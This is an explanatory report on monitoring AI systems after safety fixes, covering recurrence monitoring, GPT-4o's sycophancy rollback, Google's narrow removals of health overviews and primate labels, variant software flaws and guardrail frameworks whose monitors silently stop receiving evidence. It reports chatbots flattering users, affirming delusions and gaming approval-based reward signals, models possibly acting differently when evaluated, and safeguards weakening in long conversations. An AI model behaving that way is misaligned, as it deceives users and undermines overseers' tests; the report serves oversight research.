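# Monitoring AI systems after a safety fix

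## What does it mean to monitor an AI system after a safety fix?

Monitoring an AI system after a safety fix means checking whether a dangerous failure comes back in real use after the developer has changed the system to stop it. The systems include chatbots, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision), driving software, and algorithms that outside auditors examine. Developers usually announce the change, but an announcement doesn't show whether anyone keeps watching the conditions that produced the failure. Nobody keeps a comprehensive record of fixes that would show how often this happens, so the evidence consists of individual cases, some of them well documented.

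In this section, we use an invented example to define terms. A company runs a chatbot that answers health questions. If a user asks for the maximum dose of a common painkiller at the start of a conversation, the chatbot answers correctly. But after fifty exchanges in which the user has complained of pain several times, it sometimes recommends a dose that would damage the liver. A family publishes one such conversation, and within a day the company adds a line to the chatbot's standing instructions telling it never to recommend more than the labelled dose of this painkiller.

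The *failure condition* is the set of circumstances in which the system has failed before, here a long conversation about medication with a user in pain. A *fix* is any change a developer makes to stop a known failure, here the added line. This line is only a *partial fix* because it stops the reported instance but not every way the same hazard can arise. It names one painkiller, and the chatbot could drift in the same way when discussing sleeping pills.

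Before announcing the change, the engineers ask the chatbot the family's questions again and get a safe answer. This one-time test, done around the time of the fix, is called *fix verification*. If they had also added an automatic filter, they could have run the recorded conversation through it to see whether it would have caught the bad advice, which is called a *replay test*. They may also save the conversation and run it again on every later version of the chatbot. This *regression test* checks for a *regression*, which happens when a later change to the system brings back a fixed failure.

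The company can stop there, or it can keep sampling long medication conversations from real users and counting the dangerous doses each week. This is *recurrence monitoring*, and the *watch period* is how long the company continues it. If a new version brings the failure back three months later, the company will see the count rise if it is still monitoring; otherwise, it will probably hear about the failure from another family. A monitor on the public product also doesn't cover an *internal deployment*, such as the company's own staff using the same model to draft replies to customers.

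Coverage, recall and precision measure how well a monitor works. Suppose users hold 100,000 long medication conversations in a week and the monitor reads 20,000 of them. Its *coverage*, the share of activity that it sees, is 20%. Suppose 50 of those 20,000 contain a dangerous dose, and the monitor raises 100 alerts, of which 40 are right. Its *recall*, the share of true failures that it flags, is 80% for the conversations it reads. Its *precision*, the share of alerts that are true failures, is 40%. If the unread conversations resemble the others, about 250 conversations that week contained a dangerous dose, and the company found 40. If the company published only the 80% recall, the figure would be accurate, but readers wouldn't know that the monitor had missed about 210 dangerous conversations.

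### The kinds of fix

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on incident response in industries such as cybersecurity to describe changes that developers can make when a released model turns out to be dangerous. Six kinds of fix matter for the cases in later sections, and each leaves something unchanged.

The quickest fix is to change the model's instructions. Most chatbots work from a system prompt, text that the developer places before the user's conversation. Editing it changes what the model reads but not its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. OpenAI tried this first in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The programmer Simon Willison published a comparison of the system prompts before and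 after the change, and the earlier one included the instruction "you adapt to the user's tone and preference". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce "much of the negative impact quickly", and began rolling back the update on Monday.

A rollback replaces the current model with an older version. It removes everything the update brought, good and bad, and in this case it took about 24 hours. It leaves in place any faults the older version already had. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but the company had no pre-release test that tracked it, so the rollback restored a version that had also been released without such a test. A rollback is also temporary, because the developer will eventually want to ship a newer model, and the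 process that produced the faulty one stays in place unless someone changes it.

Retraining changes a model's learned behaviour through new example answers or different reward signals (the scores that push a model toward some responses and away from others). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed refined training techniques among the steps that would follow the rollback. Retraining can affect behaviour in situations that no instruction mentions, but the developer has to measure how far the effect extends beyond the training examples. It can also introduce faults. OpenAI's early assessment of the April update was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic.

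An added filter is a separate program that inspects requests or replies and blocks some of them. It doesn't change the model, which will still write out the dangerous dose, so the filter has to catch it every time. Any product that uses the model without the filter still has the original failure. A filter that reads one message at a time is also poorly suited to a hazard that builds up over fifty messages.

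Restricting access changes who may use the system, or for what. The company in the example could admit only adults or cap the length of conversations. The model behaves as before for everyone still within the limits. Restricting access also makes later counts harder to interpret, because halving the number of users may halve the reports of dangerous advice even if the rate per conversation stays the same.

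Withdrawing an AI system often doesn't remove all access to it. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but that nothing would change at that time in the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. OpenAI presented this as the retirement of an older model, not as a safety fix, but a withdrawal for safety reasons could leave the same gap. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one chat version was due to leave the API three days later while other variants stayed. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, during the release of GPT-5, and brought it back when paying users objected. If a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, withdrawal is hardly possible because other people already have copies.

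### What counts as monitoring

Companies use "monitoring" loosely for three different activities. Fix verification shows engineers whether the change worked on the cases they tried. General post-deployment monitoring tracks how a released system performs and how people use it, without looking for a particular past failure. Recurrence monitoring looks for one known failure, under the conditions that produced it, throughout the watch period.

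The sycophancy episode shows how easily a company can do some of this and not the rest. OpenAI spent the two days after the April release watching early usage and user feedback. This general monitoring showed the company by Sunday that something was wrong. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch checks for new versions. These regression tests are worth having, but they do not measure how often sycophantic replies reach users once a version is out.

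Writing on general monitoring has mostly addressed questions other than whether problems recur after a fix. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) sort the information that regulators need into who uses AI, how they use it, and what harm results. They observe that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standardised corrective actions. Such reporting links an incident to a correction, and recurrence monitoring would also link the correction to any incidents that follow it.

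The same gap appears in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered NIST AI 800-4. It defines the post-deployment period as beginning when a system goes into at least partial working operation, and monitoring as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'", such as tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. The survey covers only the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, and leaves out wider matters such as economic trends. Its definition of monitoring is deliberately broad, and either a single test on the day after a fix or a year of weekly counts would satisfy it.

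NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started with 23 papers and a draft set of categories. To help draft the categories, its staff also had three language models propose groupings of the abstracts. The center then held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part. The reading list grew to 87 papers by the June 2025 cut-off, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The result is a careful record of what practitioners and researchers say about monitoring, but it does not measure how much companies monitor their AI systems.

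The table below lists the six categories from this work, with NIST's question for each. The right-hand column shows how each category applies to the invented chatbot.

| Category | NIST's question | For the dosage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of medication answers that agree with drug labels |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Outages and response times |
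| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether users realise that an answer may be wrong |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to trick it into naming lethal doses |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether health answers meet legal requirements |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Effects on how people treat themselves at home |

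None of the six categories is specifically for following up on a past fix. Functionality comes closest, but a failure confined to a few long conversations would barely move an average over all medication answers. The categories sort monitoring by what it measures, so a recurrence monitor could fall under several of them, depending on the failure. Rao and colleagues also say they treat incident monitoring only briefly because it is a method that cuts across the categories. Their list of unsettled questions includes the ones closest to this subject: who is responsible for remediating an incident, what should trigger a re-evaluation, and when re-evaluation should stop.

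### Why one passed test is weak evidence

For an ordinary software bug with a known trigger, a programmer can often confirm a fix by repeating the trigger and seeing the right result. This check gives much less assurance with a language model. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software normally picks each token at random, using probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. If the dosage chatbot gave the dangerous answer in one out of ten relevant conversations, a single test would show no problem nine times in ten even without a fix. The number of tests needed depends on how rare the failure was before the fix.

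Larsen (2025) measured this variation in *The Instability of Safety*. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, under different temperatures and random seeds, and had another language model label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same label every time. For one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, a single trial agreed with the verdict from repeated trials 92.5% of the time. The labels changed very often for requests for copyrighted text but almost never for the 15 requests about self-harm. The models were also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for other systems. A hazard on which a model has had clear training may need fewer repeated trials than a borderline one.

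Drug dosing looks like one of the unstable areas. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put three cases of patients with kidney failure to six free chatbots between July and September 2025. Each of six investigators also gave the same prompts to one chatbot three times, in a new browser session each time. The recommended daily dose of antibiotic varied by 0 to 1000% of the lowest figure, so at the top of the range one answer was eleven times another. The cases were hard, with specialists themselves often giving a range, and three repeats per chatbot is a small sample. Still, an engineer who checked one of those answers would have learned little about the next.

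Turning the temperature down to zero, so that the software always takes the likeliest token, does not fully remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large open model, given the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, returned 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with one token and 8 with another. The variation arose because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token is likeliest. When the calculations were rewritten to be independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched, though the model ran more slowly. But this only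 ensures the same reply to identically worded requests, and other users will phrase the question differently.

The test may also be unrepresentative. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. Ordinary use also changes. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen even a year earlier. A test set built from the previous year's conversations would have included little of that use.

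An AI system can change after a safety fix. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. The entry for 3 March 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an update to a later model that reduces "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Nothing in the entry suggests that the update undid a safety fix. But a warning about a maximum dose is a caveat, so a developer that had fixed the dosage failure by training the model to add such warnings would have good reason to test again after a change of this kind. Hardware changes can matter too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that using a different number or version of graphics chips can significantly alter a model's responses.

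*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares chatbots' replies to the same 12 clinical scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025, while the companies were replacing the versions behind the chatbots. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to the clinical guidelines and some were further away. Some of these changes may be due to random sampling, which a comparison of this sort cannot easily separate from the effect of an update. Similarly, if a company tested its fix only once, on the day it made it, and the dangerous answer later reappeared, the company could not tell whether an update had brought the failure back or the failure had been there all along.

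## Why can a fix leave the hazard in place?

A fix can pass its verification test and still leave people exposed to the same hazard. Sometimes the developer changed too little. In other cases the fix was complete, but a later change to the system undid it or disconnected the monitor that would have shown the failure coming back.

### The fix matches only the reported case

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes at the top of search results. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of them gave misleading health advice. When someone asked for the normal range of liver blood tests, the overview listed numbers with no explanation that the range depends on age, sex, ethnicity and medication. A person with liver disease could mistake a worrying result for a normal one and put off seeing a doctor. On 11 January the newspaper reported that Google had removed the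 overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests.

Reporters then tried other wordings. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) reports that "LFT reference range" and "LFT test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) initially still brought up an overview. The failure condition is a request for normal liver values, which people can word in many ways, and the removal covered the wordings in the news story. A fix like this easily passes verification, because an engineer who types in the reported search sees no overview. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirms that the two original searches still produced no overview on the Tuesday.

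The gap may have closed quickly. Storyboard18 reports that checks several hours after the Guardian's article found no overview for any of the reworded searches, though Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode, its conversational search. Google does not comment on individual removals, so it is unclear whether the company widened the removal after reading the article or the overviews disappeared for some other reason. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* notes that the Guardian had found the same search could produce different summaries at different times. A few searches on one day therefore can't establish whether the gap closed.

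Google disputes that many of these examples were failures. It said its own clinicians had checked them and judged much of the information to be correct and backed by reliable sites. It left overviews on cancer and mental health in place because they linked to reputable sources. But links are a poor guide to whether an answer is safe. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. After correcting for their automatic checker's errors, they estimated that the linked pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Overviews that were well supported by their sources were no more likely to be accurate than those that were not. For some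 questions, the physicians had specified an inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim.

We can't tell from these results whether the liver fix held, because the study did not repeat the Guardian's searches. Its questions were also longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, and a language model graded the answers. Still, the wider hazard of confident health answers with dangerous errors was clearly present eight months after Google removed the overviews for two searches.

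Google had described a broader approach in 2024, after its overviews advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. It wrote in a company post, *AI Overviews*, that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one" and that it works on updates for broad sets of queries. It also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure is compatible with the 22.2% because the two studies sampled different questions and counted different things. A company that tracked only policy violations could miss most of the errors that worry physicians.

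### The fix hides the symptom

In 2015, a few months after Google released its Photos app, Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" (PetaPixel, *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, 2023).

Image-labelling software typically scores each possible label and displays the labels that score highest. A developer can retrain the model to improve the scores, or leave the scores alone and block certain labels. Google took the second approach. WIRED reported in January 2018 that a spokesperson had confirmed the company censored "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Whatever score the model gave "gorilla", the app could no longer attach the word to a photo, whether it showed a person or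 a gorilla.

When the reporters also searched for "African american", the app returned only a picture of a grazing antelope, and "black man" or "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of people of any race. The model may still have recognised Black people poorly, or Google may have chosen not to let the app sort people by race, but a user can't tell which from the results.

*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that the gorilla label was still missing five years later. The newspaper's test also found no labels for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, according to a summary by Business2Community. The Times attributed the gap to a continuing fear of repeating the mistake, despite big advances in computer vision.

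This test shows that the block survived for eight years, but not whether the model would still make the original error. Counting complaints wouldn't show that either, because complaints about a blocked word stop on the day of the block whether or not the model has improved. Google's engineers could find out by running a varied set of portraits through the model and counting how often the top label was a primate before the block removed it. People outside the company can't do this because they see only the labels left after the block.

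The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, files the New York Times article under two separate incidents, one for the 2015 mislabelling and one for the missing primate labels. A reader who looks up only the second will find a search feature that doesn't work, while the failure that led to it is recorded under the first.

### The fix repairs one cause out of several

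A hazard often has more than one cause. The dosage chatbot might recommend too much of a painkiller because its training text contained a wrong figure, or because its safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, as ChatGPT's have. Correcting the figure would not stop the safeguards from weakening. The sycophancy in GPT-4o may have come from several training changes, and a developer who reversed only one of them might have reduced the flattery enough to pass a test without eliminating the flattery.

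Counts of how often a fix leaves the hazard in place are hard to find for AI systems, but Stone (2022) made one for ordinary software. Stone is a member of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a patch. By 15 June 2022, researchers had detected and disclosed 18 zero-days that year that attackers were already using. Stone found that at least nine were variants of flaws that the makers had already patched. Four of the 18 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021. The proportion for the full year was a little lower, at 17 out of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

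One of the nine was in the iPhone's operating system. Attackers could make a program write data outside the memory reserved for it. The original patch checked that a certain size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum, so attackers could use a value that was too small. The patches for a flaw in Windows and another in Chromium, the code Chrome is built on, closed the routes that the demonstration attacks had taken. The underlying errors remained, and attackers reached them by different routes. Stone judged that more comprehensive patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days seen in those months.

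The count gives the share of *exploited flaws* that were variants, not the share of *patches* that failed. Software makers issue a great many patches, so nearly all of them could have held despite the nine variants. Attackers also search for variants deliberately, because adapting a known attack takes less work than inventing one. Most people who ask a chatbot about painkillers aren't trying to make it fail, but a popular chatbot has so many users that some of them will probably run into an unrepaired cause by accident.

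### A later change undoes the fix

Two of the nine flaws came back after a patch that had worked. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traced the history of one of them, in WebKit, the software that Apple's Safari browser uses to display web pages. The program sometimes released memory and then kept using it, which can let an attacker run their own code. Developers fixed this in 2013 by having the program count what was still using the memory. By Stone's account they did the job well, closing every route to the flaw, including ones nobody had reported, and adding a test.

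In December 2016 a developer removed part of this protection while tidying up the code. The edit changed 95 files, adding 1,336 lines and deleting 1,325, and its description shows that the developer believed the protection was unnecessary at that point. Stone thinks a clean-up in October had made it look unnecessary. She doubts that any reviewer could have followed the security consequences of every change in edits that large. The flaw remained for five years, until Apple patched it again in January 2022 after attackers had started using it.

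A regression test can keep passing while the same flaw is still reachable by another route. When Stone ran the 2013 test on the vulnerable version, it didn't trigger the failure, because it used the route in the original report, which other protections from 2013 still blocked. The reopened route ran through a different function. Five of the 80 tests in the same folder called that function, but none created the conditions for the failure.

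Automated systems can also undo a fix without anyone editing it. According to OpenAI's status write-up (OpenAI, 2026), a configuration update on 25 July 2026 stopped an internal service from fetching user data, and some people got errors in ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. Engineers rolled back the configuration and restored service by about 2:50 a.m. They also tried to block the faulty version from going out again, but an unnoticed bug in the deployment system kept the block from taking effect properly. An automated process then reinstalled the configuration, and the errors returned at about 4:24 a.m. The engineers rolled it back again, applied the correct block and restored service by 4:58.

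This was an outage, so it was far easier to notice than a safety failure. Errors across three products show up within minutes. If the automated process had reinstalled an old system prompt without the line about painkillers, the chatbot would have kept answering normally, and people could have detected the change only by counting dangerous doses.

Neither example involves a model losing a safe behaviour it had learned, and we can't confirm from the thyroid comparison that updates cause such losses. A lost behaviour would be harder to trace than the Safari flaw. Stone could find the edit that removed the protection because WebKit's developers record every line they change. Retraining adjusts a very large number of weights at once, so an engineer couldn't identify from a single log entry which adjustment had removed the caution about doses.

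### The monitor stops receiving the evidence

A monitor depends on other software to pass it the data it checks. If that software changes, the monitor may keep running but raise no alerts because the relevant data no longer reaches it. Its alerts may also stop reaching the part of the system that acts on them.

Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, looked for this problem in the public code of frameworks, the packages developers use to connect language models to tools, filters and logs. For each repair that the frameworks' developers had already made, Liao ran the same harmless marker through the version just before the repair and the repaired version. The marker was something the monitor should have reacted to, such as the name of a forbidden tool. The test recorded whether the marker reached the monitor and, where the monitor was supposed to trigger an action, whether the action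 followed. A case counted only if the older version missed the marker and the repaired one handled it correctly.

This procedure confirmed 18 failures across 11 groups of projects. Fourteen affected a decision with direct consequences, such as blocking an answer or stopping a tool from running. The other four affected the information available to a checking program, a safety prompt or a log. In one failure in NeMo Guardrails, a package of safety filters, the detector reported a match for a forbidden pattern, but the framework never passed the match to the step that blocks the output, so the text went through. Anyone testing only the detector would have concluded that it worked. Liao also ran ordinary functional checks on five representative cases, and they passed even though the safety path was broken.

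The study shows that such failures occur in several independent projects, but it can't show how common they are, because Liao chose cases that could be reproduced exactly and many candidates came from a search for repairs that already looked relevant. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed cases. A later review of 300 recent change requests, under a rule fixed in advance, found one confirmed case and left three undecided.

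The study also compares a broken version with its repair, and it doesn't establish for any of the 18 cases that the monitor had worked earlier. Eight of the cases involved a new kind of input that the monitor had never covered. It is therefore plausible that an update can make a working monitor miss problems it used to catch, but this study hasn't demonstrated the whole sequence.

Suppose a company's dosage chatbot gains a voice mode, users move over to it, and the spoken conversations never reach the monitor. Weekly alerts would fall, just as they would if the fix were working. To tell the difference, the company would need to know the monitor's coverage and check it again after every change to the product. Liao recommends regression tests at the points where evidence passes between frameworks, so that a test fails when a software change breaks the connection.

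### What happens when the incident closes

Companies usually track an incident with a ticket, a record that describes the problem and names the person responsible for it. For the invented chatbot, the ticket might read "recommends too much of this painkiller in long conversations", and nobody has opened one for sleeping pills. Once the fix passes its verification test, an engineer marks the ticket as resolved. While it was open, a colleague read a sample of long medication conversations every morning, but this work was temporary, so the colleague now goes back to their usual job.

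The remaining hazard went unwatched, though no one decided that it should. The ticket described the reported instance, so the company focused on that instance. Managers will now see one fewer open incident, and an engineer who wants to spend another month on the subject will have to explain why a resolved problem needs more time.

A ticket can also be marked resolved when only one company has done its share of the work. Beer (2022), another Project Zero researcher, described a flaw affecting phones with Mali graphics chips. The supplier had fixed it, but when he published his post the fix had not yet reached the affected phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others, so their users were still exposed. The same could happen if an AI company fixes a model in its own app while other businesses keep running an older version through the API.

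If the developer stops monitoring, outsiders are poorly placed to take over. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. This slightly overstates the search case, since the Guardian found misleading overviews from outside and Agnoli and colleagues later graded thousands of them. But neither could see who had read an answer or what that person did next. Storyboard18 reports that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed Google's removals but warned that the wider problem with health overviews remained. Her charity can point out the remaining hazard but can't measure it, because it has no access to Google's logs.

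### When a narrow fix is the right choice

A narrow fix can still be the right first step. Removing the overviews for two liver searches protects the next person who makes either search. Changing how the feature handles every kind of test result would presumably take longer, and people would keep reading the misleading ranges in the meantime. Google could have switched off all health overviews, but users would then have lost the accurate ones, which Google says are the vast majority. Stone, who argues for complete patches, acknowledges that protecting users quickly and fixing a flaw comprehensively "can at times be in tension".

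Google's first response to the Photos failure, removing the label, is defensible on the same grounds. The label was deeply insulting, and few people need to search their photos for gorillas. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", according to a report reproduced on ttef.in. Keeping it blocked for eight years is harder to justify this way. Google may have concluded that even one repetition would be worse than permanently losing the label, and that would be reasonable. But the block would then no longer be a stopgap, and someone should have made that decision using up-to-date evidence on how often the model still makes the error.

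Small changes are also easier to test and reverse than large ones, as the 95-file edit to WebKit illustrates. To keep fixes small, *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes putting the safety rules in a separate component that evaluates what a model is about to do. Developers could then correct a newly discovered failure there without retraining the model. Each correction would come with regression tests and be released in stages, and developers could roll it back.

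Their design also tracks what nobody has checked yet, by storing an estimate of how thoroughly people have audited each kind of case. If a hospital assistant drafts advice about a drug side effect and the estimate for that kind of advice is too low, the assistant must decline to answer or send the draft to a clinician. The case then joins a queue for checking. The unfinished part of a fix therefore affects how the system behaves, whereas a ticketing system might not record it at all. So far this is mainly a design. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrate it in two scenarios, one of them a simplified stand-in for a clinical assistant, and acknowledge that they can't yet provide empirical evidence for every use they describe.

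A company can use something simpler to keep track of a narrow fix. For the liver searches, a short note could record that the removal covered two wordings, list other wordings and other blood tests to search for, and name the person who will run those searches each week. It would also need a date for deciding whether to continue. That person should repeat each search several times and include AI Mode, where Google continued to answer the same questions.

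## Did fixes to ChatGPT and Grok hold?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and xAI, which makes Grok, have each announced fixes after public failures and promised to monitor more closely. Anyone can use both chatbots, so outsiders have checked some of the fixes. The evidence is best for ChatGPT's replies to people in distress and Grok's editing of photographs.

### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The most widely shared examples were absurd compliments, but a fix that removed only those would leave other forms of sycophancy in place. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which can mean exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its replies. An expert told Fortune (2025) that a sycophantic chatbot may also agree with a user's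 false belief about health or money, drop a correct answer when the user challenges it, or answer the same person differently after a small change in wording.

The training changes in the update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

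None of the checks before release stopped the update. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small group tries the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no sycophancy test to confirm this, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. The A/B test was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and a model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings.

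OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to list known limitations when it announced an update. In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would revise how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Nearly all of these changes take place before a release. The company acknowledged that real-world use helps it spot problems its tests miss, but it didn't promise to publish how often sycophantic replies reached users.

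The first outside checks were quick. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea as a metaphor, then said there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. That is a better answer than flattery, but it is only one response to an extreme question.

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities and left the company in late 2024, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the missing sycophancy tests were not the only issue. He also asked what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rolled-back model would pass. He published his own tests on 8 May, about ten days after the rollback began. In his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave". His assessment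 covers only one moment, but it gives some reason to doubt that returning to the earlier version had fixed the problem.

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, came to believe while talking to ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) dates the conversation to 21 days in May, so it came after the rollback. His case wasn't necessarily a regression, because the rollback had restored a version that OpenAI had also released without testing for sycophancy.

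Adler later obtained the transcript and published an analysis of it. He used classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for studying emotional use of chatbots. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, the classifiers labelled more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. Adler chose this single conversation because it had gone badly, so the results don't show how common such conversations were. But OpenAI had helped build the classifiers and could have run them on a sample of ordinary traffic during the same weeks.

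OpenAI did publish sycophancy measurements that August in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the safety tests for its next main model. On a set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also compared samples of real replies and reported, as a preliminary result, that sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5's replies to free users, and 75% less common in its replies to paying users, than with the latest GPT-4o.

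This comparison is the closest thing to recurrence monitoring in the sycophancy case, because it covers replies that real users received. It compares two models, though, rather than GPT-4o before and after the rollback. More than three months after the fix, GPT-4o was still considerably more sycophantic than its successor. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users that month, and those who chose it got the model with the worse score. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still picked the model on a given day.

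Researchers outside the company measured a different form of the problem. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* reports on a paper that had not yet been peer-reviewed. The paper used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In 42% of cases, the chatbots sided with users whose behaviour the forum's readers had judged inappropriate. Reddit readers aren't always right, and a single figure across several chatbots can't show whether ChatGPT had improved since April. But the figure does suggest that chatbots commonly agreed too readily with users that year, and that withdrawing one update could not have fixed this.

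### ChatGPT and people in distress

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. That day, the company published a statement acknowledging that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

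OpenAI made several fixes that autumn. It had recently built a router, a program that chooses which model should answer, and it announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. In its tests, such models had followed safety rules more consistently. It introduced parental controls in September. It then retrained GPT-5, the default model, with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who wrote ideal answers and rated the chatbot's replies.

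OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, describes how staff wrote a detailed guide for each area of concern, setting out what such conversations look like and which replies are acceptable. They used the guides to train the model and to track its performance "before and after deployment". The process has five steps, the last of which is to keep measuring. OpenAI also committed to adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

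OpenAI then published two kinds of figures that readers can easily confuse. The first kind describes users. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on roughly 800 million weekly users, The Decoder calculated that the first group included about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change such estimates considerably.

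The second kind describes ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI used real conversations, automated tests and clinicians' ratings to measure how much less often the updated model's replies fell short of the company's guides. The table below shows the fall in these replies by each method. OpenAI published the automated results as pass rates. For psychosis and mania, for example, the pass rate rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%.

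| Subject | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

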